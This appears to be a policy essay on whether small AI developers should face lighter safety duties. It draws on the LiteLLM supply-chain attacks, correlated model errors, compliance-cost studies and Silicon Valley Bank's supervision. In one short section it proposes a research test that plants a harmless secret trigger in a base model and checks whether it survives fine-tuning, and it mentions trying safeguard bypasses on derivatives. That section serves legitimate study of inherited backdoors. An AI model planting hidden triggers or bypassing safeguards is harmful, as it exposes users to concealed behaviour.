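Accounts of the attack's scale differ. PyPI reports that the malicious versions were available for two hours and 32 minutes, and that people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI runs the website and removed the files, so its figures probably deserve more weight. Neither download count is a count of victims, because one automated system may download the same tool many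 times a day.

FutureSearch also found 2,337 other software packages that depended on LiteLLM. Of these, 88 percent would have accepted the malicious versions, while the rest were limited to versions known to be safe. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation escaped because it was limited in the same way. Firms with the same supplier could therefore be exposed quite differently, depending on whether they had a precaution that takes very little effort.

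The attack may have affected large companies as well as small ones. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate from the security company CloudSEK, which named Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Salesforce among those potentially affected. CloudSEK was working out who might have been exposed and had not confirmed that each company was harmed.

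Seven months later, in October, an attacker took control of LiteLLM's code and published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that the attacker used a master key from a LiteLLM file that had become public in May. The company had removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. At the time, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

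Both attacks are evidence about shared tools, which are easier to poison than a model's weights and easier to replace. No AI model malfunctioned in either attack, and similar attacks have hit software that has nothing to do with AI. Still, the attacks show how fast one supplier's mistake can reach thousands of firms, and how the damage can spread from one victim to another, much as one bank's default weakens the next. PyPI explains that attackers use the credentials they steal from one developer to tamper with other packages, and then steal more credentials from the people who install those.

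### Variety, switching and repair

Fine-tuning does give products some variety. A legal assistant and a cassava app built on the same model receive different questions, have access to different data and may never run into the same flaw. But developers seem to change the same things in the same ways when they fine-tune. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how models on Hugging Face descend from one another and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. The study compared the models' tags and descriptions, such as their licences and languages, so it can't show whether they also behave alike.

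Firms can also change suppliers, as the rise of Qwen and the fall of Meta show. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later, according to Lambert and Brand. The data include only the ten most-used open models each month, so Meta may still have had some users. Although that change was fast for an industry, it would be slow in an emergency such as the October attack on LiteLLM, when somebody was trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the release.

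Switching models also removes only part of the shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities. On three of the four sets of questions, the errors in two answers had a correlation of about 0.9 when the answers came from the same model and about 0.6 when they came from different models. A correlation of 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Tools such as LiteLLM make switching much easier, but a firm that uses one then depends on that tool.

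A common supplier can also be a strength, because one repair may protect everyone. When PyPI blocked the malicious versions, it stopped new infections everywhere at once, without small firms having to do anything. If each firm had built its own tool, each tool would have needed a separate repair, and some firms would never have found the flaw. How well this works depends on who controls the copies. The provider of a closed model can change it for every customer in an afternoon, but a bad update can reach them just as quickly. An open-weight developer can publish a better version, but each firm has to adopt it and perhaps repeat its fine-tuning.

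Many small developers build on closed models rather than open ones. Longpre and colleagues cite research that puts closed models at 80 percent of usage. The large providers' models don't seem to be independent of each other either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is an old model, but Kim and colleagues found that better models agree more on their mistakes, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

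### When joint failures do extra damage

Failures with a shared cause can happen at different times. Products with the same flaw might give the same bad medical advice to one patient this week and another in the spring, and the total harm would be roughly the sum of the harm to each patient. The experiments on correlated errors measure this kind of shared flaw.

Attacks are different because the attacker chooses the time. Someone who finds a phrase that switches off a base model's safeguards, or who controls a tool that thousands of firms install, can attack all the affected firms in one night. The firms then compete for the same security experts, and their customers can't switch to a competitor that has the same problem. A faulty update from a closed provider could also affect all its customers at once. These are the AI failures most like a wave of bank failures, and the damage could well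 grow faster than the number of firms affected.

Shared errors can also do extra damage when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a bank uses one product to approve payments and another to look for fraud. If each misses 1 percent of fraudulent payments and they fail independently, one in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same payments because they share a base model, as many as one in 100 could. The danger is hard to notice because two models that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other's answer, as Gradient Institute points out.

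Hiring is a more disputed case. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this doesn't help if every employer's software makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When the employers used various language models, about 20 percent got none.

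Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. The simulation also didn't limit how many interviews one person could get. When Kim and colleagues limited each employer to one hire and each applicant to one job, those who found work got jobs they liked better on average if all the employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply to these worries, doubts that a single shared algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out altogether. A person whom everyone wrongly rejects is harmed, but it is less clear that society loses more than the sum of the individual mistakes.

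If a weapon needs only one careless developer, correlation between developers' failures can even reduce the danger. The comparison with small banks therefore works fairly well for attacks on shared models and tools, faulty updates and failed cross-checks, but poorly for most everyday errors.

### The firms or their supplier

In the example with one base model, every failure begins with the supplier, so making the 100 developers more careful would prevent none of them. If the developers were independent, only their own care would help. So when failures are correlated, most of the risk comes from the common supplier.

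Small firms can reduce the damage from a supplier's failure, but they can't prevent the failure. The packages that limited which versions of LiteLLM they accepted were safe in March, and a firm can keep a second model ready or have a person check important decisions. In October, cancelling one key would have protected every firm that installed the malicious release.

Many small firms depend on the biggest closed providers, which train frontier models and have enough revenue to fall under the stricter duties in California, New York and Illinois. But those duties concern catastrophic risk, and they might not cover a faulty update that stopped thousands of businesses from working.

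Alibaba is large too, but the states' laws may not cover it, because its open-weight models may be trained with too little compute. LiteLLM and the groups that repackage models do not need to train frontier models. They matter because so many others rely on them, and neither revenue nor compute measures that reliance. The Federal Reserve faced a similar problem with the two payment and custody banks, which it supervised more closely than some larger banks.

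The evidence so far gives little support to imposing a large developer's duties on small developers as a group because they might fail together. It gives more support to stricter duties for any supplier that many of them depend on, whatever its size.

### The data that would settle it

Researchers could test directly whether models inherit flaws from the base model they are built on. They could train a harmless secret trigger into a base model, such as a phrase that makes it reply with a particular word, and then fine-tune or distil it in the ways small firms commonly do. If the trigger survived in 90 percent of the resulting models, nearly all the firms that built on a base model would share its flaws. If only 5 percent kept it, fine-tuning would provide real protection. Researchers could also try known ways round a popular model's safeguards on its most-used derivatives.

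They would also need to know who depends on which models. The tags on Hugging Face are incomplete, and Laufer and colleagues found that a model's description was on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a method for working out which model came from which, but it assumes that no model in between is missing. Some firms fine-tune models privately and never publish them. For closed models, only the providers know how many clinics or banks use each one, and whether those customers have an alternative.

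Incident reports could supply much of the remaining evidence if they recorded the time, the base model, the exact version and the other software involved. These details might show that ten reports from ten small firms describe one failure. Investigators would also have to record how long each firm took to switch or recover and what its customers did in the meantime. With enough such cases, economists could check whether an incident that hits 100 firms costs more than 100 times as much as one that hits a single firm. Existing incident databases, which often don't even name the developer, can't show this.

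## Does compliance cost small firms more?

A regulator might ask less of small developers even if they were just as dangerous as large ones, because the same rule can take a much bigger share of a small firm's money. Economists have used surveys and wage data to test this claim for banks. The evidence for AI developers includes prices for particular safety tests and some projections of what new laws will cost.

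### Fixed and variable costs

Suppose a new rule requires every bank to hire a specialist and buy software, a fixed cost of $150,000 a year. Each bank must also check its loans, a variable cost of $200 a year for every $1 million in assets.

| Bank's assets | Fixed cost | Variable cost | Total as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $150,000 | $20,000 | 0.17% |
| $1 billion | $150,000 | $200,000 | 0.035% |
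| $10 billion | $150,000 | $2 million | 0.022% |

The smallest bank pays about eight times as large a share as the biggest, but nine tenths of that difference disappears by the time a bank reaches $1 billion. Fixed costs are therefore a reason to help very small firms, but they quickly stop mattering as firms grow. Exempting every bank below $10 billion to save each one this $150,000 would mostly benefit banks that would hardly notice the expense.

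### What community banks report

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of American state regulators, asks community bankers every year how much of their spending goes on compliance. Its chief economist analysed the answers from 2015 to 2024 in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025). Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year, roughly one in ten of the country's banks. Siems matched their answers to their financial statements and compared the smallest quarter of banks, by assets, with the largest quarter. In 2024, each bank in the smallest quarter had less than $188 million in assets, and each bank in the largest had more than $922 million.

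| Type of expense | Share spent on compliance, smallest quarter | Share spent on compliance, largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |

The ranges run from the lowest yearly average to the highest. The gap was statistically significant in all ten years for every type of expense except legal, where it was significant only in 2017. The gap was widest for consulting, perhaps because a small bank that can't justify a full-time specialist has to hire one by the hour.

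Siems and Ross conclude in *Too Small to Scale* that compliance behaves more like a fixed overhead than a variable cost. The figures support only the weaker claim that the cost is partly fixed. In most years, every bank in the largest quarter had more than four times the assets of any bank in the smallest quarter. If compliance cost every bank the same amount, and payroll grew in line with assets, the share of payroll that the largest banks spent on compliance would have been less than a quarter of the smallest banks' share. The largest banks reported about half the smallest banks' share, so a good part of the cost must grow with the bank.

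The gap is easier to judge in dollars. Bongers, writing for the Kansas City Fed, reports that the median bank with less than $250 million in assets spent 2.68 percent of its assets on overhead in 2025. Salaries and benefits made up 54 percent of community banks' overhead. At those rates, a bank with $150 million in assets has a payroll of about $2.2 million. Spending 13 percent of that on compliance instead of 7 percent would add about $130,000 a year, roughly the cost of one well-paid employee.

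Bankers estimated these shares themselves, and Siems and Ross acknowledge that one banker may label "compliance" what another labels "operations". Bankers who want lighter rules also have a reason to guess high, though so do those at larger community banks. The survey includes no giant banks, so it can't show whether compliance is cheap for them.

### Firms outside banking

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured compliance costs from job tasks and wages instead of asking firms to estimate them. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each was related to regulation, then combined the ratings with government data on wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The measure includes a large share of a compliance officer's salary and a small share of a nurse practitioner's. Under their narrowest definition of regulatory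 work, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on it.

The share of wages spent on compliance was highest at firms with around 500 employees, about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the lower share at small firms to exemptions from many rules, and the lower share at large firms to specialists, whom those firms can afford to employ full time. They found no evidence that gentler enforcement explained the pattern.

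Most of the banks in Siems's survey probably have far fewer than 500 employees. The smaller ones report spending a bigger share on compliance than the larger ones, which is the opposite of the general pattern. One likely reason is that even a tiny bank has to meet the basic rules for taking deposits, while a ten-person shop is exempt from many of the rules that apply to a department store. If so, compliance costs are low at small American firms partly because size thresholds exempt them from some rules, and those low costs don't show that the full rules would be cheap for them.

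Trebbi and colleagues leave out two costs that may matter a lot to a new company: learning the rules and paying outside lawyers or consultants. Their result still suggests that a firm may find compliance hardest just after it outgrows its exemptions, before it is big enough to use specialists efficiently. Very large firms still spend a lot on compliance in absolute terms. Trebbi and colleagues quote JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who told shareholders in 2014 that the bank would have added 13,000 compliance and control staff in three years.

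### Whether the burden harms small banks

Kress and Turk, who want stricter rules for community banks, argue that complaints about the burden leave out what those banks received in return. They estimate that the three most important new rules after the 2008 crisis cost community banks $1,078 million a year. Most of that, $793 million, came from having to check that mortgage borrowers could repay. But community banks gained about $1,215 million a year from lower deposit insurance premiums and from exemptions from a cap on debit card fees and a cut in the dividends that the Federal Reserve pays its member banks.

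The comparison works only for those three rules. Community banks' compliance costs came to about $5 billion a year, so the concessions covered roughly a quarter of them. Kress and Turk count only direct costs such as paperwork, and leave out any profitable business that a rule made a bank give up. A gain for community banks as a group may also not reach the smallest ones, because a cut in insurance premiums is worth more to a bank with more to insure, while Kress and Turk's figure for the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit, is an average of $9,225 per bank.

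Kress and Turk are more persuasive when they dispute the common claim that regulation caused the decline in the number of banks. The number with less than $10 billion in assets fell from about 6,500 in 2010 to 4,337 in 2020, but it had been falling since the mid-1990s, after changes in the law made it easier for banks to merge and open branches across state lines. Nearly all of the decline was among banks with less than $100 million in assets, and in some years up to 90 percent of the banks that left that group had grown into the next size bracket. Few new banks opened after the financial crisis, but Kress and Turk cite a study that attributes three quarters of the drop in openings to the weak economy.

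They also claim that community banks have thrived, but this is less certain for the smallest ones. In Siems's data, the smallest quarter earned a lower return on assets than the largest in eight years out of ten, though he doesn't claim that compliance was the reason. He also describes a 2016 study by Cyree, who found that small banks hired more staff, made fewer loans per employee and became less profitable after the Dodd-Frank Act. The weak economy of those years may also explain some of these changes.

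Compliance very probably takes up a larger share of spending at small banks than at large ones. The evidence that this drives many small banks out of business is much weaker. Kress and Turk took most of their cost figures from the same series of surveys as Siems, so they and Siems disagree mainly about the consequences of these costs.

### What AI safety practices cost

There is no equivalent of the bank surveys for AI developers, so the best approach is to ask what makes each safety practice more expensive. The table gives rough judgements.

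| Practice | Mostly fixed part | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Building the tests | More dangerous abilities; a model that is expensive to run |
| Red-teaming | Recruiting a skilled team | A more capable model with more ways to misuse it |
| Securing model weights | Basic security systems | Weights that more powerful attackers want; more staff and sites |
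| Incident monitoring | Keeping records and having someone on call | More users |
| Published safety framework | Drafting and legal review | More models and internal uses to cover |
| Outside audit | Explaining the business to the auditor | A more complex company; a more thorough audit |

Running an existing safety test can be very cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely AI agents handle everyday tasks, gives each model about 1,000 tasks and puts the cost at $50 to $500 per model. The prices and quantities it lists imply a cost of up to $1,050 for the most expensive model, but even a three-person start-up could afford that.

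Long tests of expensive models cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research project spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, and that running a single benchmark on a frontier model can cost $2,829. Another project found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests forecasting by replaying world events, cost about $50 a run with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Its researchers tested GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6 through monthly subscriptions of about $220 each, because paying per request might have cost ten times as much. In these cases, the cost depends on the model and the test, not on who developed the model.

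SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing a good benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A large uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, costs millions.

Tests for more dangerous capabilities also cost more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

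Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly may cost millions of dollars a year. But he finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 9- to 900-fold a year. The first developer to reach a new ability, usually a large company, therefore pays the most to test it. A small developer that reaches the same ability a year later can run the same test for much less, if the test's makers allow it.

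Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave before its public release, so most of the cost of red-teaming is skilled people's time. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by a non-profit that was calling for stricter rules, budgets for five extra staff to spend three months on evaluations and red-teaming. At San Francisco salaries, that comes to €362,500 for a model trained with 10^24 operations. The Future Society assumes the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute. It also assumes the company already has a red team, which a start-up may not have.

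**Security.** The cost of protecting a model's weights depends on who wants to steal them. A small developer with a frontier-level model would have to defend it against the same foreign intelligence agencies as a large developer, though it would have fewer employees to vet and fewer offices to guard. A developer that plans to publish its weights has to protect them only until release. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service never holds the weights. The Future Society's estimate leaves out cybersecurity, which the draft law it studied required.

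Much of the cost of monitoring grows with use. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites an estimate that evaluation can take 10 to 15 percent of what an organisation spends on running language models in its products. A small firm would pay about the same share as a large one. For example, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts after its testing incidents. If each review cost two cents, the bill would be $184,000, and a developer with a thousandth of the traffic would pay $184. The fixed part is harder for a small firm, because someone has to be able to recognise an emergency and report it within 24 hours, even at weekends, and a three-person company has few people to share that duty.

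Writing a safety framework takes lawyers and engineers about as long at a company with a thousand customers as at one with a million. Later developers can save some of this work by borrowing from frameworks that large companies have published. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California also lets developers put the information for a transparency report in a longer document, such as the system card that often accompanies a new model. A developer that already publishes system cards would have little extra to write.

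The cost of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor has to establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, and to keep monitoring it between full audits. A company with 30 employees and one model would be much quicker to examine than Google.

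Financial audits suggest that a substantial fixed cost would remain. Kress and Turk cite a government estimate that auditing internal controls on financial reporting cost small listed companies about $250,000 a year on average. The Dodd-Frank Act exempted these companies from the audits.

### Estimates for AI laws

Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what California's SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315 will cost developers. The closest is an estimate for an early version of New York's RAISE Act. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several leading language models to estimate from the bill's text how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

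The first year of compliance would cost between $108,000 and $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, a lawyer's wage in a Californian government study that Rinehart uses elsewhere. At $395 an hour, which he gives as a market rate for outside engineers, the highest estimate comes to about $1.1 million. That is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 22 percent for one with $5 million.

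These figures are language models' guesses for a bill that required regular outside audits. Of the three states' final laws, only Illinois's will add the cost of such audits. Counting only working hours also leaves out the price of computing power and secret software flaws.

Official estimates are not much more reliable. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examines a federal rule proposed under the Biden administration, which would have required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department every three months. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for "between zero and 15 companies". Rinehart divides this by 15 to get 333 hours each. If the rule had covered only five companies, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each. Three industry groups said the total was much too low. A 2018 review by Congress's auditors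 found that agencies had made large errors when estimating paperwork, with some estimates too high and others too low.

For the EU, The Future Society compared the cost of compliance with the total investment needed to build a model.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
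| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows about 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost grows less than twofold. On these assumptions, most of the cost is fixed. The largest fixed item is €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society based that figure mainly on the European Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems.

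The percentages may understate the cost of compliance, because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips even though a developer can reuse them for its next model. The European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model with 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros. If training cost €30 million, the same compliance bill would be 3.3 percent of it, about eight times The Future Society's figure. The analysis predates the final Act and uses a European Parliament draft that The Future Society considered the strictest version under discussion.

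Critics of the Act often quote much higher percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. The €400,000 figure is less than half of what The Future Society expects for even the smallest model in its table. The percentages differ largely because the projects differ in size. €400,000 is 17 percent of the cost of a €2.4 million project but 0.02 percent of the cost of a €2 billion one.

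### A small share of whose budget?

Supporters of AI safety laws often answer complaints about cost by pointing to how much frontier developers already spend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive training run to date, which has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Even several million dollars for safety duties is small by comparison.

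Whether the reply works depends on the developer. The table compares a basic compliance programme costing $1 million, close to The Future Society's figures, with a thorough one costing $5 million.

| Developer | Spending on training | $1 million programme | $5 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | $500 million | 0.2% | 1% |
| Arcee AI, for its large run in early 2026 | $20 million | 5% | 25% |
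| University group with a biological tool | $500,000 | 200% | 1,000% |
| Start-up fine-tuning an open model | $10,000 | 10,000% | 50,000% |

The reply is convincing for the frontier company but fails for the last two. Arcee is a harder case because it could probably find $1 million, but a team of five, The Future Society's figure, would equal a sixth of Arcee's 30 employees. A small developer may also struggle to recruit such people at any salary, because the large companies want them too.

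The state laws, however, don't apply to anyone in the bottom half of the table, because they cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. At the prices behind the Commission's estimate, a run of that size would cost hundreds of millions of euros. Chips have since improved, but even if such a run now cost only $50 million, a $1 million compliance programme would be 2 percent of that. The compute threshold therefore excludes nearly every developer that couldn't afford to comply. The $500 million revenue threshold mostly exempts companies that have raised a lot of money but not yet earned much.

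Those companies could still have grounds for complaint. Investors may have given them money specifically for research. Testing can also delay a release, and none of these estimates includes the sales a developer might lose while it waits. As computing gets cheaper, poorer companies will cross 10^26 operations, and the revenue threshold will then protect some that need it.

The burden argument can also help decide where to set a revenue threshold. Suppose the full set of duties costs $5 million a year. That would be 5 percent of revenue for a company at $100 million, the threshold in the earlier version of SB 53, and 1 percent at the $500 million that California chose. At the $100 billion in the Texas proposal that Appenzeller and Perault liked, it would be 0.005 percent. A legislature could reasonably prefer $500 million to $100 million for this reason, but the cost of compliance can't justify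 exempting a company with $50 billion in revenue.

A compliance cost of 1 percent also gives a developer little reason to stay below $500 million. Siems describes research showing that banks near a size threshold grow more slowly than others, but an AI company that gave up a year of growth to save $5 million would usually lose more than it saved. Penalties and the publicity from disclosure might discourage a company from crossing the threshold more than the cost of compliance would.

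### Relief for firms that are still dangerous

A high cost relative to revenue makes a rule hard for a firm to afford, but it isn't evidence that the firm's models are safe. Suppose a test costs $300,000, and two developers each have a 2 percent chance of releasing a model that does $100 million of harm to outsiders. The test would halve that chance, preventing $1 million of expected harm in each case. If one developer has revenue of $1 billion and the other has $3 million, the test would cost the first 0.03 percent of its revenue and the second 10 percent.

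The test costs $300,000 and prevents $1 million of expected harm at either developer. If a legislature exempts the small developer because 10 percent of its revenue is too much to spend, outsiders bear that extra $1 million of expected harm so that the developer can save $300,000. Even if the government paid for the test, the public would come out $700,000 ahead. But if the small developer's chance of causing the harm were only 0.1 percent, the test would prevent just $50,000 of expected harm and wouldn't be worth $300,000, even if the developer could easily afford it. The case for an exemption therefore depends on the developer's risk rather than its revenue, which is the same in both cases.

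Bank regulators have found ways to reduce the burden on small banks without assuming that they are safe. Switzerland gives them a simpler capital rule with a higher minimum, and the American concessions that Kress and Turk describe work partly as subsidies. Similar relief for AI would work best where the cost is fixed and the work is easy to share. Building a test costs far more than running it, so a small developer could avoid most of the expense by using a test someone else built. Relief is harder to design for securing model weights, because weaker security on an equally dangerous model would invite theft.

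Some small developers might close if they had to pay for safety work themselves, which may be a good reason to subsidise them. But if a company can stay in business only by skipping a test that is worth more than it costs, it is staying open by putting other people at risk.

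## Do scarce supervisors justify a size cutoff?

Even if a regulator exempted no firm on grounds of cost, it would still have to choose which firms to inspect. It should spend each hour of inspection where that hour prevents the most expected harm. That isn't always at the most dangerous firm, because inspectors usually find more in their first week at a firm than in their tenth.

### Where the next hour does most good

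Suppose a regulator oversees one large developer and ten small ones, and has time for five inspections a year. The first inspection of any developer prevents 10 percent of the harm expected from it that year. A second inspection of the same developer prevents another 5 percent, a third another 2.5 percent, and so on. Under a size cutoff, the large developer gets all five inspections.

If the expected harm is $100 million at the large developer and $1 million at each small one, the cutoff gives the right answer. Even the fifth inspection of the large developer prevents $625,000 of harm, compared with $100,000 for the first inspection of a small one. The table compares this case with two in which one small developer is unusually dangerous.

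| Expected harm from the large developer | Expected harm from the riskiest small developer | Harm prevented with a size cutoff | Harm prevented by the best use of five inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $19.4 million | $19.4 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $19.4 million | $20.8 million |
| $20 million | $100 million | $3.9 million | $20.8 million |

In the middle row, the cutoff misses a dangerous firm but still prevents nearly all the harm that five inspections could, because the large developer should still get four of them. In the last row, the cutoff prevents less than a fifth of the harm that five inspections could.

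A regulator won't know which row is true, but it could give up one inspection of the large developer and use the time for a quick look at all ten small ones. If the first row is true, this prevents $625,000 less harm than the cutoff would. If the last row is true and the quick look identifies the dangerous developer, it prevents about $15.6 million more. If those are the only two possibilities, the quick look is worthwhile whenever the last row has more than about a 4 percent chance of being true.

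### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows its category

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) shows how a size cutoff can misdirect supervisors. At the end of 2017, it had about $50 billion in assets, which was then the threshold for stricter rules. Federal Reserve examiners had begun discussing the move to large-bank supervision with SVB's managers, according to the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Then Congress passed the 2018 law that Kress and Turk want to repeal, and the Fed raised its threshold for closer supervision to $100 billion. SVB stayed under regional-bank supervision for at least three more years.

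The Fed used a computer model to recommend how many hours examiners should spend on each regional bank. For SVB, the recommendation was 4,870 hours in 2019 and 3,920 in 2020, including just 50 hours each year for liquidity, the risk that later caused the bank to fail. Officials told the inspector general that the Fed had developed the model for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. SVB's examiners spent more time than recommended, but their hours fell as the bank grew.

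| Year | Assets at year end | Examiner hours | Hours per $1 billion of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost $70 billion | 7,919 | About 115 |
| 2020 | $113 billion | 6,872 | About 61 |
| 2022 | About $210 billion | 24,719 | About 118 |

The pandemic explains part of the drop in 2020, but the hours had already fallen in 2019. During the pandemic, the Fed paused on-site work at regional banks and cancelled five examinations of SVB, which it considered low-risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants.

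SVB first passed $100 billion in December 2020 and forecast further growth. The rule used an average over four quarters, so the stricter standards applied only from June 2021, and the Federal Reserve began staffing a large-bank team around then. The Fed found in its own review that supervisors had held back earlier, partly because senior officials worried that supervisors would "pull forward" the large-bank rules. Staff described the change as a "cliff effect". Even after SVB crossed the threshold, some rules would not apply for years. Its first stress test by the Fed, which would have estimated its losses in a severe recession, was due in 2024.

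By then the bank no longer existed. It had put its customers' deposits, most of them too large to be fully insured, into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By that autumn its unrealised losses exceeded its capital. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. The next day they asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank. Davis Polk, a law firm, cites an official estimate that the failure cost the deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

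Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote that the contagion had "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve’s tailoring framework", as quoted in Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. In American regulation, "tailoring" means matching rules to a bank's size and risk. The Fed had therefore underestimated how much harm a bank of SVB's size could do, as well as how quickly a bank could reach that size.

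### Lighter rules or unused powers

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review blames Silicon Valley Bank's managers and board first. It also blames the Fed for failing to appreciate the bank's weaknesses, for acting too slowly on those it found, and for a tailoring policy that reduced standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. In interviews, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no formal policy required this.

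The review estimates that under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to respond. But the review also says stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm’s failure", according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). SVB might also have limited its growth to avoid some of those requirements.

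Others argue that supervisors already had the powers they needed and used them badly. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed had put SVB's parent company on a watch list in June 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make the bank fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

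Davis Polk points out that the inspector general blamed the 2018 changes only for weak supervision during the period when SVB had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and did not blame a less assertive culture. Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Fed when it relaxed the rules, says he told examiners to stop fussing over routine matters and concentrate on serious risks such as interest rates and liquidity. He takes the 31 findings as evidence that they ignored this advice. As Davis Polk notes, outsiders can't check what he told examiners without a transcript or his notes.

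The dispute continued in September 2026, when Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Fed, announced the first findings of a new review by outside investigators. The investigators blamed SVB's failure on a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not on deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. But Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, explains that the findings assess three earlier government reviews, so they mainly reinterpret old evidence. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, still blames the Fed's own policy decisions.

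Both explanations are plausible because they fit different periods. Until 2021, the size cutoff left SVB with a small supervisory team that had little experience of large banks. After that, SVB had a larger team and three times as many examiner hours as in 2019, yet supervisors still acted too slowly. A lower threshold would have brought the larger team sooner but would not by itself have made that team act faster. Examiners' time prevents harm only if they look at the right risk and can make the bank respond.

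SVB's failure shows that a fixed threshold works badly when a bank grows rapidly. It isn't evidence that a small bank deserves as much attention as a giant one, since SVB had over $200 billion in assets when it failed. Petrou (2025), in *Why Scoring is Better Than Tailoring*, notes that regulators had reserved the right to move a risky bank into a stricter category but in practice relied almost entirely on size. She would score banks instead.

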